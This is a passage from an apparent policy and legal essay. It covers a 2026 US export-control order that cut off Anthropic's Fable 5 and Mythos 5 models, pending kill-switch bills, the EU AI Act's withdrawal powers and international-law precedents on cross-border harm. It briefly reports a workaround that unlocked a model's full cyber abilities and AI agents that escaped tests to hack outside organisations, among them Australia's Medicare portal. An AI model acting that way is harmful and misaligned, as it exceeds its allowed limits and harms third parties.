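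The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Whether the order made anyone safer is less clear. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days could have used any of several other models instead.

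That is the company's account of its own product, and the other side's is more alarming. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. The government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments happen at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

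### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check it to see whether they need a licence.

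With an "is informed" letter, the bureau privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Commerce had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

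Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's theory therefore works only if the models are controlled technology, there is a real risk that foreign military intelligence will benefit from them, and there is an export to which the licence can apply.

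The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights, its numerical parameters, fit this definition best, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify which controlled items they were needed for. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give the government some factual basis for seeing a risk. But they consider it unprecedented to move from a risk in a few named countries to a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

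The export is the most disputed element. An export usually crosses a border, but the law also recognises a "deemed export". If an American engineer hands controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats it as a shipment to China. A Fable 5 user receives nothing of that kind. She types a request and gets an answer, and the weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau explained in 2016 that technology is not released just because someone could access it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also said that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that legislators did not think the department already had that power.

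Commerce could answer that using a model can amount to obtaining it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay replies by analogy that the regulations exempt ordinary finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from a finished program to its source code.

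The government has a better argument about the model's outputs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the answers themselves, which the user does receive, might be controlled technology if they contain information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. But this argument only supports controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning a student who wants help with an essay, the government has to show that Anthropic's filters can't block the dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on how serious the bypass was.

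Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", which seems fair for part of the order. The framework is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone affected. The company may have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June over the shutdown. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The company called the harm "existential", arguing that competitive ground lost during a suspension can't be regained.

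Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model's answers count as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate sanctions statute. Anthropic was not a party, and as the case began it publicly thanked the administration for working with the company.

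No ruling or dismissal has been reported, and the case may well end without a decision on the main question. Legion sued eleven days after the order, and the controls were gone a week later. American courts generally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to remedy. They make an exception when a defendant has stopped voluntarily and could easily start again. Lutnick's warning that he might reimpose the controls would help Legion argue that this exception applies.

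The episode weakens the claim that a government answers to courts. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the usual judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show something more serious, for example that the official had no authority at all or violated the Constitution. An order can also have its effect in 18 days, while a lawsuit usually takes months. Members of Congress responded faster, but they could only ask questions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve, in a letter published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could return.

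### An order without reasons

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and his department did not publish the letter. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass. Ball complained at the time that he had no text to draw on and "no actual policy to criticize".

Lutnick gave no reasons, so nobody could tell what he thought made a model too dangerous. Hoefer distinguishes two possible tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government asks whether a model lets an adversary do something he couldn't do with what is available elsewhere. Under a capability test, it asks only whether the model has a sensitive ability at all. Anthropic's defence, that weaker models could do the same, is a good answer to the first test but irrelevant to the second. A rival that wanted to avoid a similar letter needed to know which test applied, and nearly every leading model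 might fail the capability test.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a public description of the bypass could have taught other people to use it, and "is informed" letters are normally private. But the government could have described the evidence to Anthropic in writing and told the public what standard it was applying, without revealing the technique to anyone else. Privacy also makes more sense when a letter concerns one chip seller and one Chinese customer than when it affects hundreds of millions of people. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish a temporary control once it has identified the technical features that worry it. The bureau has since published rules on related matters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce issued an interim rule that month on Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted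 chips abroad.

Urgency is a stronger defence. If officials believed on a Friday afternoon that anyone could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool, they could hardly wait months for a public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that letters of this kind don't need the interdepartmental review that licence applications go through, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An emergency justifies acting first and explaining later, but it does not justify a refusal "until further notice". Lutnick could have ordered a hold, a refusal that lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it with reasons. A ten-day hold would have been just as fast, and would have required him to make his case by 22 June or let the models return.

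The lack of reasons also invited suspicion that the order was a punishment. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon over the supply chain designations, and Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find "a government takes you at your word". He may be right about Anthropic's publicity, but that doesn't explain why the order left comparable models alone. One of the best reasons for giving a government the decision is that it can bind all builders at once, but in June the government formally bound only Anthropic.

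The government's informal influence went further. On 26 June OpenAI said it would give its new model, GPT-5.6, first to partners whose names it had shared with the government, because the administration had asked it to. Altman said this wasn't quite the process he thought optimal. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. So the government can influence every builder by making an example of one, but the others then have to guess what it expects of them.

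### Sorting people by nationality

A flaw in a hospital's software is equally dangerous whether an American or a foreigner exploits it. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, including the bypass, while a British government scientist and Legion's Canadian programmers could not. The order stopped the criminal only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. If the company had checked passports, it could have complied by cutting off only foreigners, which would have left the supposedly dangerous capability available to Americans.

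The government can reply that it has other ways of dealing with people at home. It can arrest a hacker in Ohio but can do very little about one in Saint Petersburg, so it makes some sense to cut off the people whom its criminal law doesn't reach. This would justify distinguishing by location, but not barring the French student in Boston, whom the police can arrest as easily as her American roommate. It also doesn't explain why Britain and Canada, which extradite suspects to the United States, got the same treatment as Russia.

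Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If this was the real concern, a narrower order barring only China and a few other countries would have matched both the danger and the regulation Lutnick cited, although users can disguise their location.

Officials most likely used export law because it was the quickest tool available. It gives them power over transfers to foreigners, so they had to treat a danger that had little to do with nationality as a problem about foreigners before they could act on it. That is a good reason to write a law that addresses such dangers directly.

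### What a statute would add

Anthropic wants such a law. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, it objected to the order but said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Amodei had supported a similar law in an essay earlier that month, on the condition that it protect companies against political favouritism. Sacks has accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators, and new rules may well burden a big company less than a small one, but Anthropic held this position even when a government used the power against it.

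Ball illustrates what the process might look like with the way the US Food and Drug Administration refuses a drug. Congress has listed the allowed grounds for refusal. The agency must explain in writing what is wrong, and the manufacturer can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Ball doesn't want a similar agency for AI, but he thinks officials who are short of time and technical knowledge and hostile to the company are badly placed to judge how serious a bypass is.

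Several proposals in Congress would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describe the bills already introduced. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) covers a draft by Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

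| Measure | What would trigger a stop | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A serious incident outside structured testing, involving a large commercial system | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | In a House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A finding that developing, deploying or internally using a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House; one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
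| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | A model that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence; advanced development would also pause | Congress, through the ban itself, until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | A judgement that an advanced model is unsafe to release | The government; the extent of its power was still under discussion | In negotiation in mid-September, with no published text |
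| White House accord | None | The companies themselves | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to Fable 5. It responds to incidents, and nobody has shown that the bypass caused one. It also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old, so it could meet the revenue threshold only if the law counted the whole Claude family as one system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover that event either, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would at least require companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of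 up to $20 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurs. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios that there is heavy commercial pressure to rush checks done just before release, and that unreleased models can be misused or leak. She would rather have the government assess each company's most capable models every quarter. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter, would make the decision. But he would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard if the evidence was as thin as Anthropic says. The bill's prospects depend partly on a dispute over state laws. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, wants to let states keep stricter rules, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to her changes.

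Of the four proposals, the Senate draft is closest to what Anthropic asked for, because a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. That question may matter more than the court challenge, because judges are likely to defer to a competent test and would have little basis for a ruling without one.

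A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead have Congress ban a class of capabilities in advance, so no official would have to judge each new model. This approach has a democratic advantage, because voters, more than engineers, should decide how much catastrophic risk their country accepts. The class would need careful definition, because the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation, and some existing models can already do a good deal of both. If a model had to meet only one criterion, the ban might cover products already on sale.

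The White House accord gives the government no new power to block an AI capability. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. The auditor may find a danger that the company overlooked, and the board may act on the finding. If the board doesn't, the government has only the tool it used in June, an export letter.

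Voters can hold a government to account for an order like the one in June, but only slowly, and along with everything else they vote on. They have begun to take an interest in AI. In one exit poll at the November elections, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, but Trump remains president and can veto what Congress passes. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

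### What foreigners would get

As their sponsors and the press have described them, none of the proposals gives foreigners a say. The Department of Homeland Security would consult other American officials under the AI Kill Switch Act, and the company could go to court under the Senate draft. A hospital in Nairobi would not be consulted and could not go to court, whether it feared an attack by the model or needed the model to defend itself. Foreigners would still benefit when the United States stopped something that threatened everyone, but they would depend on Americans noticing the threat and caring enough to act.

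The June easing shows how a home government may treat foreign users when it decides who gets access. Early that month, Anthropic was extending Glasswing to organisations abroad. After the shutdown, the government first approved American organisations to use Mythos 5, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

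Congress could easily write something better into law. It could require the government to notify allied countries before or just after an emergency order, exempt foreign testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute from the order, and publish its reasons where a foreign regulator could examine them. A foreign government would then have a claim to be heard, but only for as long as Congress kept these requirements in the law.

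## The case for other countries that would be affected

A government's first job is to protect the people who live under it. When a company in California releases a model that can break into hospital computers, it endangers a hospital in Nairobi the same day. Kenyans can't vote in American elections or avoid the risk by not using the company's products. The only government responsible for protecting them has no part in the decision.

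The lack of consent matters because the gains and the risks go to different people. The builder gets revenue from a release, and its home state gets taxes, jobs and perhaps a military advantage. An affected state bears the effects of the capability but has no jurisdiction over its builder, and it gets a much smaller share of the gains. The builder and its home state are therefore likely to accept more risk than they would if all of it fell on them, just as a factory owner has little reason to buy a filter when the smoke drifts over somebody else's farm.

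But this argument doesn't justify a veto. Countries affect one another all the time. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil pay more, yet hardly anyone thinks Brazil should be able to stop it. If each of nearly 200 states could block a model, the most cautious government would decide for all the others, including those that wanted the model for their own defence. Some governments also represent their people poorly. The argument better supports a claim to advance warning, access to the evidence, a hearing before the decision, and compensation if the harm occurs.

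### What a state can refuse at home

A state's power is strongest in its own territory, where it can forbid the sale or use of a model without anyone's permission. The European Union has a detailed procedure for using this power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

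A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. Before any fine, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code. The office is short of staff for this work, and Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising such models by 2030.

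The article requires the Commission to have a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU before it can ask for safeguards, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this makes the harshest measure the easiest to justify. EU courts would probably correct this by requiring any withdrawal to be proportionate. The Commission must also give written reasons for its binding decisions, which the US Commerce Department did not do in June.

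These powers have applied to providers since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office began to use them within weeks. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans formal proceedings against both. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that these are likely to start in December but may be delayed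 to January.

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies might well challenge this broad reading in court. If they won, the EU would have no say over a dangerous model until somebody offered it for sale.

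Even on the broad reading, the Commission can do little about an attack from outside the EU. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of business, according to Springlex's annotated copy of the text, *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A withdrawal therefore ends supply only in the EU's 27 member countries. A criminal elsewhere could still rent the same model and use it against a hospital in Lisbon.

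Open-weight models make this worse, because the criminal doesn't need the builder's cooperation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 finished the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated break-in once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. A European ban on Kimi K3 would not remove copies in Moscow.

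The threat of withdrawal may still change what a builder does elsewhere. Losing about 450 million consumers is expensive, and a company may find it simpler to add a safeguard everywhere than to maintain a separate European version. But this influence depends on the size of a country's market, not on how exposed its people are. If Kenya passed the same provision as Article 93, few builders would change what they do.

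### Making law for people abroad

Kenya could, to some extent, make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to release a model that harms Kenyans. International law lets a state legislate about conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory, and about foreign conduct directed against its security. A careless release fits the effects principle better than the security one, since the builder isn't targeting anyone. States disagree about how substantial and how foreseeable the effects must be.

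Enforcement is much more limited. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Kenya could arrest the company's chief executive if he visited the country, but it couldn't send police to San Francisco. It could request his extradition, but extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and releasing a powerful model is not generally a crime in the United States.

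Some states get around this by controlling something that other countries need. The United States applies its export rules to certain goods made abroad with American technology. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. The drives were made outside the United States, but the rules covered them because the production equipment was based on American technology. The Netherlands doesn't host a leading AI developer, but it has comparable leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few other affected states have such leverage, so they have to rely on what the builder's home state owes them.

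### The duty not to let harm cross a border

International lawyers generally begin with a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate in 1935. The tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. In 1941 the tribunal added the general principle that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

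The smelter belonged to a private company, but Canada was still responsible. This matters most for AI, because a home state can't simply reply that it didn't build the model. The tribunal let the smelter keep operating but limited its emissions. A comparable order for an AI model would require safeguards and monitoring.

The precedent has weaknesses, though. The two governments' agreement, reproduced in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*, required the tribunal to apply American law and practice as well as international law, so the award is imperfect evidence of what international law alone required. Fumes also cause damage directly, whereas a model usually does harm only when a person misuses it, perhaps in a third country. The victim may never learn which model the attacker used, so clear and convincing evidence would be hard to find.

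*Corfu Channel* (1949), the first case the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided, is easier to apply to computers because its principle does not depend on smoke, water or any other physical substance. Under that principle, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The case arose in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The court found that Albania must have known about the minelaying and should have warned the approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines.

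A state's duty to warn other countries depends on what it knows. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If the agent ran on servers in the United States, the harm came from American territory about as directly as the fumes came from Canada. But the duty to warn binds the American state, which would have had to know about the intrusion. A company that keeps quiet about an incident also keeps its home government from learning what would oblige it to act.

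*Corfu Channel* also limits what a victim may do on its own. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's permission. The court held unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though the sweep had found mines. A country that feared a model in an American data centre would face the same legal objection if it sent agents to switch the machines off.

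### A hearing without a veto

A government can object before any harm has happened, as Spain did in the 1950s when France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees to generate electricity. The water normally flowed into Spain. France promised to return the same amount before the border, but Spain argued that the project needed Spain's agreement under an 1866 treaty.

The tribunal in the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* disagreed in 1957. It held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and give Spain's interests a reasonable place in the plans, but didn't need Spain's consent. The tribunal reasoned that requiring prior agreement would let one state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition" take away the other's right to act, which would amount to a "right of veto".

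The builder's home state would cite this case against any foreign veto over an AI release. But the tribunal noted that Spain had not claimed the works would pollute the water, and that nobody had clearly asserted an abnormal risk. France was going to return the water. The decision shows that an affected state can't veto a project merely because it objects. It gives much less guidance on a project that might cause a disaster.

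In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ considered the risk of pollution from two paper-pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage to another state's environment. Under this duty of due diligence, a state has to make a serious effort but doesn't have to succeed. It must adopt suitable rules and enforce them against private companies. The court added that general international law now requires a prior environmental assessment of industrial projects that might cause significant harm across a border, though each state decides what the assessment contains.

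By analogy, a home state would have to examine how a model might affect people abroad before letting a company release it. The American scheme of June 2026 would hardly satisfy this duty, because companies can decline to take part. Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks in its system cards, but it writes the cards itself, and they don't cover which countries are least able to cope.

Argentina got little out of its victory. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate before authorising the mills, but not its duties to prevent pollution. Argentina's only remedy for the breach was the court's declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly. The one mill that had been built stayed open. Four years earlier, the judges had voted 14 to one against suspending construction while the case went on. A state can therefore break its duty to notify and negotiate with another state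 and still finish the project.

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is a closer parallel to the AI problem. Greenhouse gases come from countless private sources in many countries, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The judges still held unanimously that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate private emitters. Customary law arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, so this duty binds even states that have signed no climate treaty. The court did not accept that a state escapes responsibility because many others contribute to the same harm.

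This would be useful to a country facing builders in several states, each saying that its rivals are just as dangerous. But the court could rely on decades of agreed climate science, and it was interpreting environmental duties. Nobody has comparable evidence of how much a given model raises the risk of an epidemic. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though governments and courts take them seriously.

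### Where lawyers disagree about digital harm

Lawyers who doubt that the no-harm rule covers AI can point out that it grew out of disputes over air pollution and rivers. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm. They apply only to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". Releasing a virus clearly qualifies, and the articles cover even a low probability of disaster, which is the most anyone can currently show about AI and biology. A bank run doesn't qualify, and a ransomware attack is a less clear case because it targets data but can force a hospital to turn away ambulances.

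The draft articles would also give an affected state something close to a power to pause an activity. If it has reasonable grounds to fear an activity in another state, and that state hasn't notified it, it can ask for consultations. During the consultations, the other state must reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This would suit AI fairly well, because a few weeks' delay harms a builder much less than a permanent refusal. But states have never turned the articles into a treaty, and customary law probably doesn't require a suspension.

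Governments disagree about whether *Corfu Channel* imposes a duty of due diligence in computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said that it does. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States told a UN group of experts much the same. In 2015 an earlier UN group, whose members included Britain and the United States, had listed the idea among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. The US position matters for AI because the United States hosts most of the leading AI builders, and this is the rule that other countries would most want to use against it.

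Even supporters of the duty usually read it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by independent experts, accepts the duty but ties it to particular cyber operations that a state knows or should know about. Most of its contributors rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. On their view, the US government must act if it learns that someone in Virginia is attacking a Kenyan hospital, but it doesn't have to stop a company from selling a tool that might make such attacks easier.

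An affected state can reply that this distinction made more sense when attack tools were ordinary software that anyone could write. There are only a few leading AI companies, and their home governments know who they are and can watch what they release, which is much easier than supervising every hacker in the country. This is a good reason for the law to change, but a court would want to see states accepting the wider duty before enforcing it.

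### Who may sue, and where

Normally a state can sue only for an injury to itself or its own nationals. But a state owes some duties to the whole community of states, and lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all". The ICJ introduced the idea in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company and lost because the claim belonged to Canada. In passing, the court contrasted such private claims with the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, in which every state has a legal interest.

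Decades passed before any country won a case based on this remark. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), Belgium complained that Senegal had neither prosecuted nor extradited Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, who was living in Dakar. Both countries had joined the UN convention against torture. The court held that each party owes its duties under the convention to all the others, so Belgium could sue without showing any injury of its own. In 2022 the court applied the same reasoning in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a case about the treatment of the Rohingya minority. The Gambia is thousands of miles from Myanmar, but it could sue because it is a party to the Genocide Convention.

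If preventing catastrophic AI harm were an obligation owed to all, a country wouldn't have to wait for an attack on its own hospitals before complaining. The climate opinion supports this, since the court treated the customary duty to protect the climate as owed to all. But no treaty creates such a duty for AI. The nearest candidate is the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires states to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. A complainant might argue that a government violates it by tolerating the sale of a model that substantially helps people develop such weapons. This argument is untested, and complaints under the convention go to the UN Security Council, not the ICJ.

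Even when a state has standing, the ICJ can hear its case only if the defendant has consented. In the cases above, Senegal and Myanmar had consented by joining treaties that send disputes to the court, and Albania had accepted its jurisdiction in a letter. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has no general acceptance in place. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention, it reserved the right to refuse consent in each case, so The Gambia could not have brought the same complaint against the United States without its consent.

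The International Court of Justice cannot judge a state without its consent, however important the duty at issue. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia over a treaty it had made with Indonesia, which was occupying East Timor. The court agreed that states owe everyone a duty to respect self-determination, but it wrote that the nature of that duty and the rule of consent were "two different things". It declined to decide the case because it would first have had to judge Indonesia, which had not consented. For the same reason, a country that couldn't sue the United States over an AI model could not get a ruling on American conduct by suing Britain for helping to test the model.

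### When a public promise binds

France's nuclear tests in the Pacific suggest a way for affected states to get a binding commitment without a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over fallout from its atmospheric tests. The court told France to avoid tests that would spread fallout while the case was pending. France refused to take part in the case and continued testing. In 1974, however, the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would move its tests underground after that year's series.

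The court decided in December 1974 that these statements bound France. A state can take on a legal obligation by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. Since France now had to stop, the court saw nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

An American president could similarly bind the United States by declaring that it will not allow the release of a specified kind of model before consulting other governments. Unlike a treaty, the declaration wouldn't need the Senate's approval, but it would have to be clear and intended to be legally binding. The White House accord of September falls far short because it is voluntary and describes what companies should do, not what the United States will do. A promise from Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't bind the United States either, since a company's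 executives can't speak for the state.

A promise also covers only what it mentions. In 1995 New Zealand went back to the ICJ when France announced new underground tests. The court dismissed the request because its 1974 judgment had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Likewise, a company that promised not to release a model could keep using it internally.

### Exclusion from the means of defence

In 2026, many affected states worried less about Mythos existing than about being unable to use it. A state can want both to keep a capability from attackers and to use it for its own defence without contradiction.

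Britain's AI Security Institute was at first the only body outside the United States known to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The EU had to negotiate, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May. On 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the sensitive question of how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return remained open. A government that lets a foreign company's model search its networks for security flaws also has to worry about who else will learn of them.

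The American government also had a say, even before its June order. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos* relays CNBC's report that Anthropic had told Brussels it needed Washington's permission, and that the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. OpenAI had given the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, so companies evidently didn't all face the same obstacle.

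ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) notes that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. If the EU, with its large market and power to impose fines, needed months to obtain an older model, a poorer country has little chance of obtaining one on its own.

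In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha argues that such countries get less warning and less time to prepare, and have no part in deciding what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold that suits a rich country with well-staffed security teams may be much too high for one whose health ministry still runs unsupported software. Nugraha's complaint is fair, although Anthropic's expansion to more than 15 countries in June reduced the exclusion somewhat.

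It is less clear how much the excluded countries lost. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who take the dependence seriously, point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A ministry can fix those without a frontier model. It also benefits when Glasswing partners repair common software, though those repairs don't protect a system that only one country runs, such as a national identity database.

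No general rule of international law obliges a state or a company to share a defensive tool. *Corfu Channel* offers an argument for a more modest duty to warn others of known dangers. Albania had to warn ships about the mines in its waters, though it didn't have to lend anyone a minesweeper. On that reasoning, if the American government learns of a serious flaw in a system that Kenya relies on, it should tell Kenya, even if Kenya never gets the model that found the flaw. The warning would have to be private, because a public one would also help attackers.

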